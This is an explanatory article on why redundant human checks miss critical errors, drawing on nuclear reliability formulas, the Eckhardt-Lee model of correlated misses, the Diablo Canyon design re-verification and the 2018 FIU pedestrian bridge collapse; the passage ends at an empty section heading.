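# Why redundant human checking still lets critical failures through in high-consequence systems

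## What a second check is supposed to do

Redundant checking means having a second person, firm or agency examine work that lives depend on, to catch mistakes before they cause harm. Most high-consequence industries rely on it. A control-room operator lines up a set of valves and a colleague confirms their positions. Two nurses compare a syringe with the prescription. One engineering firm designs a bridge and another qualified firm examines the design, in what engineers call peer review. Quality assurance adds procedures, records and audits meant to show that people did and checked the work as required. Some checks now involve software, either as the checker or as the source of the work being checked.

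Redundant checks catch many errors, but they also let through more than the number of checkers would suggest. Some serious accidents came from faults that several competent people had a chance to catch.

### Faults that wait

A latent failure is a fault in a design, component, software or procedure that does no visible harm until other conditions expose it. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), contrast such faults with active errors, the unsafe acts that trigger an accident and that investigators later identify as its immediate cause. *Undetected Latent Failures of Safety-Related Systems* (Lydell, 1998) surveys cases of latent failure in nuclear plants from 1980 to 1997.

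The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania included a clear example. The plant's second reactor had an emergency system to supply water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, if the normal supply stopped. When that happened, the emergency pumps started as designed, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines. Running the plant with both valves closed violated its licence.

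A presidential commission under John Kemeny reconstructed the scene in the control room. Fourteen seconds into the accident an operator noted that the emergency pumps were running. He did not notice two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of them; nobody could explain why he missed the other. The commission also found that when shifts changed, nobody systematically checked the status of the plant and the line-up of its valves. (The closed valves did not destroy the reactor core. Operators opened them after about eight minutes, and most of the harm came from a relief valve that had stuck open.)

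The feedwater system had redundancy, which means that more than one person or device can do the same safety task, so one can fail without harm. A second line helps if a pump seizes or a pipe leaks, but not if a single maintenance job leaves the valves on both lines shut. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason, and the idea applies to people as much as to equipment.

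### Multiplying miss rates

A checker's miss rate is the probability of missing an error that is present. Ordinary work rarely reveals this rate because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. To measure it, researchers place known errors, called seeded errors, among real items and count how many the checkers catch.

If a checker misses 10% of errors, 100 out of 1,000 get through. If a second checker misses 10% of those, ten remain, or 1% of the total. A third checker of the same quality would leave one, and five checkers in all would leave one error in 100,000. By this calculation, known as the product rule, several mediocre checkers would together make a very reliable system.

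The rule holds only if the checks are statistically independent, meaning that one checker missing an error does not make another checker more likely to miss it. Industry uses the word differently. There, independent verification means a check by people who did not do the original work, and the term describes who reports to whom. Two firms with no common staff will still tend to overlook the same things if their people learned from the same textbook and received the same drawings. Organisational separation may reduce this overlap, but it does not guarantee statistical independence.

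Dependence is the degree to which one checker's miss makes the next checker's miss more likely. Under complete dependence, the second checker misses everything the first one missed, so the pair catches no more errors than the first checker would alone.

### The nuclear industry's formulas

The best-known attempt to quantify dependence comes from nuclear risk analysis. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) consider one person who does a task and another, equally accurate, who checks it. If the two are independent, the probability that an error gets past both is the square of one person's error probability. They call such independence "most unusual". Complete dependence is also unusual, though less so, and most real pairs fall in between.

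Dependence is continuous, but they simplify it to five levels. N is the second checker's basic miss rate, meaning the rate if the first checker's result made no difference. The table gives the second checker's miss rate on errors that the first has already missed, with an example for two checkers who each have a basic rate of 10%.

| Level of dependence | Miss rate after a first miss | At N = 10% | Both miss |
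|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Each formula can be read as assuming that the second checker repeats the first one's miss some fraction of the time, and otherwise checks afresh and misses with probability N. If the second checker repeats the miss half the time, the probability that both miss, given that the first has, is (1 + N)/2. Repeating it one time in seven gives the moderate formula, and one time in twenty gives the low one.

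Suppose a plant with high dependence replaces its second checker with a better one, so that N falls from 10% to 1%. The miss rate after a first miss falls only from 55% to 50.5% because, on that reading, half of the second checker's checks are still copies. Keeping the original checker and reducing the dependence from high to low would bring the rate down to 14.5%. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) accordingly lets analysts use fixed values of 5%, 15% and 50% for the three middle levels whenever the basic rate is 1% or lower.

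Analysts must use judgement to choose the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann advise them to assume more dependence when two actions are close in space or time, when they concern related functions, and when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibility. They also advise analysts to choose the higher level when in doubt, and to be suspicious of a very low joint failure probability for a worker and a checker. These guidelines are awkward for anyone organising a check, because the obvious second checker is a nearby colleague with the same training. In their worked example of a reactor emergency, Bell and Swain assign high dependence between the two control-room operators, and low to moderate dependence between them and the shift supervisor.

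How a check is done matters as well as who does it. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone rechecking the arithmetic on a tax return. They assign a high level of dependence to adding a column of figures from top to bottom a second time, and a low level to adding it from bottom to top instead. The second method is more likely to expose a slip, even though the person, the figures and the time spent are the same.

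Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the scheme's levels do not cover the range of possible dependence consistently, and the table does have a gap between high and complete dependence. Swain and Guttmann left this gap because intermediate values would change the joint probability only slightly, by a factor of two at most. A more serious criticism is that the levels describe how strongly two failures are linked but not why. In 2021 the NRC published a model for analyzing how the failure of one action changes the circumstances in which people carry out the next.

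The formulas still need a value for N. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (final edition, 1983) lists miss rates for different kinds of checking. Someone who checks routine work misses 10% of errors with written material and 20% without it. In a one-off check where something has alerted the checker, the miss rate is 5%. It falls to 1% if the checker has to take an active part, such as making a measurement, and to 0.1% if the checker's own safety depends on the state of the equipment. A second checker on a routine task misses 50%, and the analyst may claim no credit for a third.

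The estimates therefore differ by a factor of 500, depending on what the check requires and what the checker has at stake. They are rough. Bell and Swain say that most of the handbook's error probabilities are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, because data from the plants were scarce. The uncertainty ranges rest on subjective judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. The ranking of active checks above passive ones deserves more trust than any single value, and the 10% and 50% figures are best read as informed opinion.

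### Errors that are hard for everyone

Contact can make two checkers less independent, as when the second sees the first one's signature and relaxes. But even checkers who never meet and don't know each other's results can miss the same errors far more often than the product of their individual miss rates predicts.

The argument comes from software engineering in the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make flight-control programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, examined how much independent development would improve reliability. They started from the premise that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers who work separately will still tend to fail on the same ones.

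Carried over to checking, the model runs as follows. Give each error a difficulty, d, the share of all qualified checkers who would miss it. Draw two checkers at random and let them work without contact. For an error of difficulty d, the chance that both miss it is d × d. The chance that both miss an error picked at random is therefore the average of d² over all errors. By a standard identity,

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

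The first term on the right is what the product rule predicts. The second is the variance in how hard errors are to find. Since a variance is never negative, the product rule is either right or too optimistic, and it is right only if every error is equally hard to find. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low average failure rate is not evidence of independence. Checkers can miss very few errors and still miss nearly all the same ones.

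An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 90% of errors are easy, and checkers miss them 2% of the time. The other 10% are hard, and checkers miss them 82% of the time. The average miss rate is still 10% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%).

Again there are 1,000 errors, 900 easy to find and 100 hard. The first checker misses 18 easy ones and 82 hard ones, so the share of hard errors rises from a tenth to about four-fifths of those left for the second checker. The second checker finds nearly all the remaining easy errors but only about 15 of the hard ones. About 68 errors survive, or 6.8%, compared with the 1% given by the product rule.

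Each added checker helps less than the one before, because nearly all the remaining errors are hard and each new person misses 82% of the hard ones. Five checkers together miss 3.7% of errors, about 3,700 times the 0.001% that the product rule predicts. Reducing the miss rate to 1% takes twelve people, whereas two would be enough if they missed errors independently.

The example also shows a weakness in using the nuclear formulas for a long chain of checkers. Under the formulas, each further checker at a fixed level of dependence catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. When errors vary in difficulty, that fraction shrinks. In the example, the second checker misses 68% of the errors the first one left, and the third misses 82% of those the second left. This makes giving no credit for a third routine checker seem less harsh.

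Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example for programs that vote, where the system fails if a majority of versions fail. They assumed that about 99% of inputs would cause no program to fail, and that even the hardest inputs would cause only one program in ten to fail. Even with this mild variation in difficulty, five versions improved on a single one by a factor of only about a hundred, compared with more than a hundred thousand if failures were independent. Reducing the failure probability below one in a billion took seventeen versions, rather than the five predicted under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how difficulty varies, and chose this distribution because it seemed reasonable.

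The model needs two qualifications when it is applied to people instead of programs. It leaves out any influence of one checker on another, which would usually make matters worse. Experiments have tested both this influence and the effect the model describes. The model also gives an average over all pairs that could be drawn from a single population, so a particular pair can do better. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, and the same would be true of two checkers with no blind spots in common. How hard an error is to find depends on both the error and the kind of checker. A flaw that is nearly invisible on a drawing may be obvious to someone who repeats the calculation from scratch.

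### How checks fail

Miss rates and dependence measure how often checks fail together. Checks can fail together for different reasons, which need different remedies. A hard error is one that most checkers of a given kind would miss even if each worked alone and with full attention, so adding more checkers of that kind does little to catch it.

Checkers may also miss an easy error because they share an assumption. Kelly and Boring reproduce an NRC account of a radiation treatment in November 1991. A physicist picked up a patient's chart beside the console and programmed the machine from it. He and a physician then verified that the printed settings matched the chart. They did, but the chart belonged to another patient, and even a careful comparison could not have revealed that. The mistake came to light because an observer happened to ask how long the treatment would take, and the two men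 gave very different answers.

Missing scope means the error lies outside what anyone asked the checker to examine. In another example from Swain and Guttmann, a tax preparer who works from a client's records will pass on a false but believable expense even if every sum is right. The checker's miss rate for such errors is 100%, whatever it is for others.

People can put less effort into a check because someone else is also responsible for it, which psychologists call social loafing. When the other checker is a machine, the related risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic system's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

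Finally, a check can detect a problem but achieve nothing because nobody acts on the warning. Kelly and Boring include another case, from November 1992, in which a radioactive source stayed inside an 82-year-old woman after a cancer treatment. The radiation monitor in the room flashed red. Three technologists and a physician knew of the alarm but thought the monitor was faulty. They reset it and sent her back to her nursing home without using the available portable meter. The source remained in her body for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the NRC's medical consultant judged that the radiation had probably contributed to her death.

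## Diablo Canyon: design errors found after the licence was granted

Diablo Canyon is a nuclear plant with two reactors on the California coast. On 22 September 1981 the NRC licensed the first, Unit 1, to load fuel and run at up to 5% of full power. Six days later the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported a mistake in the earthquake analysis. Engineers analysing Unit 1 had used a drawing of Unit 2, which is its mirror image. Unit 1 held no fuel yet, and PG&E agreed to load none until it had resolved the problem. On 19 November the NRC suspended the licence and ordered PG&E to bring in outside engineers to check the design.

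Those engineers redid many of the original calculations, so the case shows what redoing calculations can reveal in a design that has already passed the approvals needed for a licence. Teledyne Engineering Services managed the outside check, called the Independent Design Verification Program (IDVP). The main accounts are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983) and Teledyne's *IDVP Final Report* (1983).

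### Right parts, wrong places

The drawing showed the layout of the containment annulus, a ring-shaped space just inside the wall of the reactor's containment building, where a steel framework supports pipes and equipment.

In an earthquake, each part of such a framework sways according to its stiffness and the weight it carries. For each location, engineers therefore calculate a response spectrum, a curve showing the greatest acceleration an item there would undergo, depending on its natural frequency of vibration. The item's supports must withstand a force of roughly its mass times that acceleration.

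A mirrored layout puts every beam and pipe on the opposite side of the ring, so an analyst who works from it reads off the shaking for the wrong side. This gives wrong loads wherever one side is heavier or more flexible than the other. In a hypothetical case, a pump sits where the peak acceleration is 2 g (twice the acceleration of gravity), but the matching spot on the other side reaches only 1 g. The pump's supports will then have half the strength they need. Another pump may get supports twice as strong as necessary, so the results as a whole need not look suspiciously weak.

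The mistake was a latent failure that was hard to catch by checking. The drawing was genuine, and a colleague who compared the calculation with it would have found that they agreed, just as the two men in the radiation case found that the printed settings agreed with the wrong patient's chart.

The plant had received several approvals in the meantime. NRC staff had published their safety evaluation in 1974 and supplemented it repeatedly. In July 1981 a licensing board approved PG&E's quality-assurance program, according to the Joint Intervenors (1983), opponents of the plant who were parties to the licensing case. The commissioners cleared the licence the day before the NRC issued it.

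The quality-assurance program looked much worse when reviewers examined how PG&E and its contractors had used it. R. F. Reedy, one of the firms in the outside check, audited PG&E and nine of its design contractors. Five of the ten had no quality-assurance manual or had not applied it to this work. Two more, including PG&E, had manuals that seemed to leave out some of the federal requirements. Only three had put an acceptable program into practice. This is partly because the NRC's requirements date from June 1970, two years after the plant received its construction permit. But the licensing board gave its approval in 1981, and within months the NRC's own staff found serious weaknesses in how PG&E had carried out the program.

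### Air conditioners at a third of their weight

NRC investigators soon found another wrong input. PG&E's engineers had apparently underestimated the weight of safety equipment held up by steel braces, according to *US panel spots key errors in A-plant's quake safety*, an October 1981 news report in the Christian Science Monitor. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #100*, a column for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a similar error, possibly the same one. Five large air-conditioning units hung near the top of the containment building. Each weighed 150,000 pounds, but the designers had assumed 45,000.

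In an earthquake, the units would have pulled on their supports more than three times as hard as the designers expected, and might have fallen on emergency equipment below. PG&E added supports for the 525,000 pounds the designers had left out.

Routine independent verification, which was separate from the later outside program, should have caught this error. Lochbaum explains that one engineer prepares such a calculation and a second is supposed to check both the arithmetic and whether the calculation applies to the real object. The arithmetic may well have been right, but a reviewer who accepts the stated weight can repeat it perfectly and still approve supports that are far too weak.

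### Who may check

The order of 19 November covered earthquake-related work that contractors had done before June 1978. In a letter the same day, the NRC's staff extended the check to other design work, including PG&E's own. PG&E was to propose the firms that would do the checking, and the NRC would approve or reject them after hearing from the plant's opponents and the governor of California.

In February 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, wrote to two members of Congress about how the agency would judge candidate reviewers. The letter is attached in full to *Diablo Canyon License Suspension* (Zerbe, 1983), a briefing for the commissioners. Palladino called competence the most important factor. Independence came next, and meant the ability to give an objective technical judgement, with no previous involvement in the particular activities under review. The reviewers also needed a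 reputation for integrity.

To judge independence, the NRC would consider five things:

- whether PG&E had hired the firm or person before for similar earthquake design work
- whether PG&E had ever employed the individual
- whether the individual held a significant amount of PG&E stock
- whether anyone in the individual's household worked for PG&E
- whether any relative worked for PG&E as a manager

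The reviewers also had to either record all comments on draft reports and any changes that followed, or issue only a final report that PG&E had not seen in advance.

These criteria cover loyalty and money, but not whether the new engineers would tend to miss the same things as the old ones. The passage of time created some difference anyway. Teledyne Engineering Services noted that few of the people on any side had worked on nuclear design in the late 1960s, and worried that reviewers trained in the methods of the 1980s would mark down older work unfairly. Judging older work by newer methods could raise false alarms, but it also made the reviewers less likely to accept an old assumption without noticing it.

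The NRC approved Teledyne to manage the program. Robert L. Cloud and Associates reviewed the earthquake design, Reedy reviewed quality assurance, and Stone & Webster reviewed the other safety systems. The choice of Cloud shows that even the financial test was hard to meet. PG&E had already engaged the firm before the order, and the NRC investigated PG&E's comments on the firm's draft report. In February 1982 Cloud's firm wrote that the project had grown to about 60–70% of its recent billings. NRC inspectors examined conflict-of-interest statements and interviewed staff in confidence, covering more than three-quarters of the people on the program. They found no financial interest or management pressure that would disqualify anyone.

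### From a sample to a second design

The reviewers first identified which organisations had designed what, and audited their quality assurance. They then examined a sample of structures and systems in depth, reviewing drawings and specifications, visiting the plant, and making their own calculations. If a problem might also affect equipment outside the sample, they looked for it there too.

Cloud's engineers began with the auxiliary building, which houses the control room. They rebuilt the model of how it would move in an earthquake and compared the results with the original, allowing differences of up to 15%. Several quantities differed by more than that, including the stiffness of the soil under part of the building. Some of the differences arose because the building did not match the design drawings. The difference in soil stiffness mattered little, because varying the stiffness changed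 the building's important natural periods by only 6–12%.

Stone & Webster's work on steam leaks is a clearer example of what recalculation can add. Its engineers calculated the pressure and temperature that a broken steam pipe would cause in two areas outside containment, using their own computer program and input data and without referring to the earlier calculations. They got higher values, and traced the difference to unsuitable input data and to the original contractor's computer program, which gave lower temperatures and could not properly model adjoining compartments. PG&E agreed to redo all calculations of this type, since equipment has to survive the conditions they predict.

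The sample's early seismic results were bad enough that in 1982 PG&E decided to review the seismic design of every safety-related structure, system and component, with help from the engineering company Bechtel. From then on, the outside reviewers mainly checked this new work instead of the old. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged that the combined effort was deep and broad enough to amount to designing the plant again. Cloud's firm alone sent PG&E almost 1,200 formal requests for information.

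The reviewers still checked only a sample of the work. In the auxiliary building, they covered about 80% of the new analyses of motion but only 15% of the files on the strength of individual members. They also found that PG&E's new computer model of the control-room floor had the supporting walls in the wrong places. PG&E corrected the model, and the floor proved strong enough. But the people who made this mistake were repairing a plant whose troubles had begun with a layout error, and they knew that outsiders would check their work.

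In addition to relying on the program, the NRC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to analyse the annulus structure and some of the piping independently. Brookhaven found discrepancies in the original masses, modelling assumptions and response spectra.

### What the 321 files contained

Whenever a reviewer had a concern, the program opened a numbered file and made it public before anyone knew whether the concern was valid. By 30 June 1983 there were 321 files. The reviewers graded valid concerns as follows.

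| Grade | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | Design criteria or operating limits exceeded; needs a physical change or a new operating procedure | 24, together with class B |
| Class B | Criteria or limits exceeded, but better calculations or retesting can resolve the problem | Included above |
| Class C | Incorrect engineering or installation, with criteria and limits still met | 44 |
| Class D | Error that does not affect safety-related equipment | 0 |
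| Deviation | Departure from standard procedure, with no mistake in the design itself | 60 |

The program often gave a joint A/B grade, so separate counts for A and B would mean little. The figures for class C and for deviations come from a slightly earlier and narrower count, in which Teledyne Engineering Services covered 271 files.

Of all 321 files, the reviewers classed 25 as findings, their most serious category. These were the 24 class A and B errors and one missing record of a pipe inspection. They merged another 47 files with those findings because the subjects were similar. A further 137 were observations, which covered class C errors and deviations. The reviewers dismissed 108 as invalid or inappropriate, and four remained unresolved.

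Teledyne reasonably objected when newspapers and opponents sometimes spoke of hundreds of errors, since a third of the files contained no valid concern. The count of 25 is also a poor measure of what was wrong, because one finding concerned a single valve support while another covered the re-evaluation of the entire turbine building. NRC staff testified that most class A errors were of relatively minor significance, and the reviewers did not work out whether any finding would have created a substantial safety hazard. The repairs give a better idea of the scale. PG&E made numerous changes to the annulus, the fuel-handling building and the turbine building, strengthened or moved many pipe supports, and added bracing to cable trays and equipment cabinets.

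For comparison, URS/Blume, the original earthquake contractor, had its own engineers review its work, choosing people who had worked little or not at all on the structures they examined. They made 150 comments, mostly about the state of calculation files and the verification of computer programs, and 108 of these proved to have little or no bearing on the plant's safety in an earthquake. The comparison is imperfect because PG&E changed the review's purpose partway through.

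### Errors between firms

Teledyne Engineering Services traced most of the findings to two basic causes. Design groups mishandled information when they passed it to one another, and poor records made earlier decisions hard to interpret. Teledyne's main example of the first cause was the mirror-image drawing.

The plant's history made such handovers unusually frequent. PG&E and its contractors did the seismic design of Unit 1 in the late 1960s, when methods were rudimentary, and redid it in the late 1970s so that the plant would withstand a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the Hosgri fault. The work spanned 15 years and many firms, and Teledyne added that this was the first nuclear plant PG&E had designed. An engineer could work carefully from data that someone elsewhere had chosen wrongly, and a checker at the engineer's firm would have received the same data.

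PG&E mainly blamed changing technology and requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted these explanations but held that management was more fundamentally at fault, because PG&E's managers had not recognised that the new earthquake requirements called for a rigorous, well-controlled redesign. Some errors fitted no pattern. One pipe support had too wide a gap, and a required support was missing. Better control of handovers might not have prevented either error.

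### The part nobody recalculated

PG&E had rechecked all the safety-related earthquake design, but for other hazards the reviewers had examined three systems in depth: the emergency feedwater supply, the control-room ventilation and part of the electrical supply. They had then checked the rest of the plant for five types of problem. At hearings in October and November 1983, the governor and the Joint Intervenors argued that this review of other hazards was too narrow.

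They pointed first to gaps in coverage. PG&E had listed 61 contractors on safety-related work, and the program included nine. It left out 43 because they had contributed little to the final design, and nine more for other reasons. Two of those nine, Teledyne and Cloud, were reviewers in the program and had worked on the plant before, so they would have been reviewing themselves. Nobody had therefore checked their earlier work, although Teledyne's project manager agreed that somebody should. PG&E also could not say firmly how much of the non-earthquake design anyone had checked. The Joint Intervenors quote estimates from one PG&E witness ranging from about 50% to 80%.

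The opponents' deeper objection was to how the reviewers had chosen the sample. The reviewers had relied on engineering judgement instead of picking at random, and no statistician had helped plan the program. George Apostolakis, an expert witness for the opponents, warned that concentrating on the most complex systems could make the plant look better than it was, because a company may give its hardest work to its best engineers. Francisco Samaniego, another of their experts, testified that no valid method exists for projecting from a sample chosen by judgement to the rest of a population.

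PG&E and the NRC defended the use of judgement over random sampling. In the testimony attached by Zerbe, PG&E argued that the parts of a design depend on one another, so examining a whole system tests how they fit together, while examining randomly chosen components would not. The three systems covered air, water and electricity, and the work of different design teams. When the reviewers found electrical cables too close together in the ventilation system, they had cable spacing checked in every other system. The NRC's staff added that errors differ enormously in importance, so an engineer would learn much less from an estimate of how many remained than from a close look at the quality of the designers' judgement.

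Experienced engineers who choose where to look can find more serious errors than random sampling would, and the early earthquake sample revealed enough problems to justify reviewing everything. But those findings do not show how many errors remain elsewhere. If errors vary in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the ones designers did not think of may also be where reviewers do not think to look. Tracing known problems through the plant helps find only problems of a known type.

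PG&E eventually hired a statistician, Stan Kaplan, who defended the choice of sample. According to the Joint Intervenors, he also testified that the plant might contain 40 undiscovered breaches of its licensing criteria, even if one treated the sample as random. The reviewers told the hearing that they had not tried to find every error, and that no reasonable verification program could, but they thought it very unlikely that a significant one remained. For the systems outside the sample, they relied on engineering judgement, because nobody had recalculated those designs in the same depth.

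## The Florida International University bridge: a peer review that missed the failing joint

The reviewers at Diablo Canyon disclosed that they had recalculated only part of the design. In Miami, an engineering firm certified the plans for a whole footbridge without checking its joints, one of which failed.

Florida International University (FIU) was building a pedestrian bridge over SW 8th Street, an eight-lane road beside its campus. On 15 March 2018 the 174-foot, 950-ton main span fell onto cars waiting at a red light, killing six people and injuring ten. The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

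### The joint at the north end

The bridge was a truss, a frame of straight members joined in triangles. A typical truss bridge has two trusses, usually of steel, one along each side. This one had a single row of concrete members down the middle, between a concrete deck and canopy, so the failure of any one member would bring down the span. At the north end, a diagonal called member 11 sloped down to meet member 12, the last upright, at the deck.

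Member 11, a diagonal, met the deck at about 32 degrees. Like the foot of a leaning ladder, it pushed both down and outward, towards the end of the span. The builder had cast the members on top of the deck after the deck hardened, so friction between the two layers of concrete, and steel bars running through both, had to stop the foot of the diagonal from sliding.

The strength of such a joint depends on the steel and on the clamping force, which is the downward force that presses the two surfaces together. With the values chosen by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, the standard formula becomes

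strength = 0.9 × (strength of the steel + clamping force).

The steel contributed 288 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). The table compares FIGG's other figures with those the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) calculated after the collapse.

| | FIGG's design | FHWA's check |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways push on the joint | 978 kips | 1,806–1,846 kips |
| Clamping force | 1,233 kips | 967 kips |
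| Strength of the joint | 1,369 kips | 1,130 kips |
| Push as a share of strength | 71% | about 160% |

The loads include the safety factors that designers must apply, so the last row means that the joint fell far short of the design rules, not that it was carrying 1.6 times what it could bear. The joint at the other end of the span looked worse on paper, with a load more than twice its calculated strength. It held because the thicker concrete around it gave it strength that nobody had planned.

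FIGG overestimated the failed joint's strength by about a fifth, mainly because it applied a safety factor in the wrong direction. Designers normally multiply a bridge's own weight by 1.25 to be cautious. But weight also presses this joint together and helps it hold, so overstating the weight makes the joint look stronger than it is. FIGG also counted temporary loads, such as pedestrians, towards the force pressing the joint together.

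FIGG made a larger error in calculating the sideways push, which it underestimated by nearly half. Four FHWA engineers each modelled the unfinished span with different software, and their results agreed to within about 2%. FIGG's figure came from a model of the finished bridge, in which a pylon and a second span would have resisted much of the push, but the second span had not been built in March 2018. FIGG's model of the main span standing alone gave an even lower figure, but another of its models gave 1,990 kips. The NTSB could not determine why FIGG had not used the higher result.

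A reviewer could have spotted the inconsistency without a computer. A diagonal at this angle pushes sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it presses down, so FIGG's downward clamping force of 1,233 kips would come with a sideways push of about 1,990 kips. FIGG took the downward force from the model that gave 1,990, but took the sideways force from the model that gave about half as much.

### What the rules required and what FIGG bought

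The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) required an outside peer review because the bridge was an unusual type. Under the department's manual, the reviewer had to verify the design with different software and an independent process, not just check the designer's plans and calculations. The NRC's criteria for the Diablo Canyon reviewers, by contrast, had dealt mainly with competence, money and loyalty. The reviewing firm could have no other role in the project. For complex concrete bridges, it also needed at least three licensed engineers, each with five years' experience in that kind of design.

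FIGG had planned to have another of its offices do the review, and had not included an outside firm in its price. At a meeting on 30 June 2016, FDOT told FIGG that an internal review was not acceptable. Louis Berger, another engineering firm, then offered to do the work for $110,000 in ten weeks. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. On 10 August Louis Berger told FIGG that its price covered a very thorough review and that a lower fee might mean less effort, but asked for the chance to make a final offer. The next day it agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

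Louis Berger's engineer built a computer model of the finished bridge, using different software from FIGG's, and calculated the forces in its members. He did not analyse the joints or any stage of construction. He later told investigators he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time agreed with FIGG did not allow it. He also said the construction stages were outside his scope. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope in the contract, and noted that the applicable design standards required analysis of the construction stages.

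Correcting only one of these omissions might not have been enough. The joint could have passed a check based on the finished bridge, because the pylon and second span would have reduced the load on the joint. Modelling the construction stages would have given more accurate forces, but someone would still have had to compare them with the joint's strength.

The state's manual was partly at fault because it did not explicitly require reviewers to check every joint. The NTSB concluded that requiring this check, and having a qualified firm do it, might have prevented the collapse.

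Louis Berger was not qualified for this work under the state's rules. FDOT had rejected the firm's 2013 application because its engineers' résumés did not show enough relevant experience. FDOT's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and Louis Berger sent FIGG a printout of the listing. FIGG did not ask for the official letter that qualified firms receive, and FDOT did not check its own records.

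It is unclear how much the missing qualification mattered. The reviewer knew that the joints needed checking, so he did not leave them out through ignorance. A commentary published by the American Concrete Institute disputes that the bridge was complex, although it agrees that the design was unique. A more experienced firm might have insisted on a larger budget or refused to certify the plans, but it would have faced the same pressure on price.

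### A certificate without exceptions

In February 2017 Louis Berger signed and sealed a letter certifying that an independent review had verified the plans for the span and that the plans complied with state and federal requirements. The certifying statement made no exception for the joints or the construction stages.

The state's comment system also lists 37 reviewers of the plans, from FIU, FDOT, FHWA, the county and their consultants. FDOT said its own review was high-level and included no calculations, and noted that such projects also required a peer review to verify the design. FDOT had agreed to accept the nearly finished plans for the span without the peer-review documents due at that stage.

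FDOT's engineers had nevertheless come close to identifying the problem. According to FDOT's draft minutes of the June 2016 meeting, the engineers told FIGG to pay particular attention to sliding forces at the joints at every construction stage that involved tightening the steel. In September they recommended sloping concrete blocks where the truss members met the deck and canopy at the end of the span. FIGG concluded that its analysis did not require the blocks and that pedestrians might trip over them. FDOT never made the recommendation a formal comment that FIGG had to resolve.

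### Nineteen days of cracks

The joint began to crack as soon as the span carried its own weight, which gave everyone a second chance to find the error. On 24 February 2018, while removing temporary supports in the yard beside the road, workers heard a loud crack and found damage at the foot of member 11. Bolton, Perez and Associates, the firm inspecting construction for FIU, reported the damage four days later, said that one crack needed special attention, and asked whether the designer, FIGG, had expected it. On 7 March FIGG asked for a clearer description of where the cracks were and said it expected the builder, MCM, to seal those at member 11.

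On 10 March a crew moved the span onto its piers and then loosened steel rods that had compressed member 11 during the move. The cracks grew to more than 0.6 inches wide, over 40 times the limit of about 0.016 inches that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. Some were three to four inches deep. Florida's specifications generally treat any crack deeper than half an inch as structural and require a signed evaluation from the engineer of record, the licensed engineer responsible for the design. The question therefore went back to FIGG.

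MCM sent FIGG photographs on 12 March and asked for an immediate response. FIGG replied the next morning that it saw no safety issue. That evening it recommended tightening the rods again, because the cracks had been smaller before the crew loosened them. But tightening a rod in a sloping member adds about 1.6 times as much sideways force as clamping force. A crew retightened the rods on 15 March, and the span fell immediately afterwards.

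FIGG's reassurance passed from one organisation to the next. Structural Technologies, the contractor hired to tighten the rods, wrote on 14 March that the engineer of record needed to analyse the bridge before any more work. MCM answered that FIGG had already confirmed that the cracks were not a safety concern. At 9 a.m. the next day, FIGG's engineer of record told FDOT, FIU, MCM and Bolton, Perez the same thing. He had looked at the cracks an hour earlier, and Bolton, Perez's minutes of the meeting record him saying that they looked more significant in person than in the photographs. FIGG's minutes omit the remark and record that nobody at the meeting expressed concern about the span's safety.

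Bolton, Perez said afterwards that the participants had asked for a peer review of the repair plan before the work began. But a crew was already preparing to tighten the rods. The firm had learned of this only at the meeting, too late to bring in its specialist inspector, so it sent two of its own employees to watch. FIGG had told the builder to stop if the cracks grew. The employee watching the cracks saw no growth, and the work continued until the collapse.

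Several of these organisations could have had the road closed. FDOT controlled it, Bolton, Perez could have acted with FDOT and FIU to close it, and FIGG's engineer of record had the authority and the duty to protect the public. FIGG and MCM had already obtained a full closure for the day of the move.

According to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019), FIU had no licensed engineers on staff and has maintained that it relied on professionals to alert it to safety concerns. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that every organisation appeared to have reasoned that if the engineer of record said it was OK, it must be.

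Counting the organisations at the meeting therefore exaggerates the number of checks. All five knew about the cracks, but the other four had no calculations of their own to challenge FIGG's view that the span was safe. In Swain and Guttmann's terms, this is close to complete dependence. FIGG was also badly placed to judge, because the correct diagnosis would have exposed a mistake in its own design. Social loafing is a poor explanation, since MCM and Bolton, Perez photographed the cracks and reported them repeatedly. They needed someone outside FIGG to work out whether the joint could hold, and they needed the road closed in the meantime.

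### FIGG's objections

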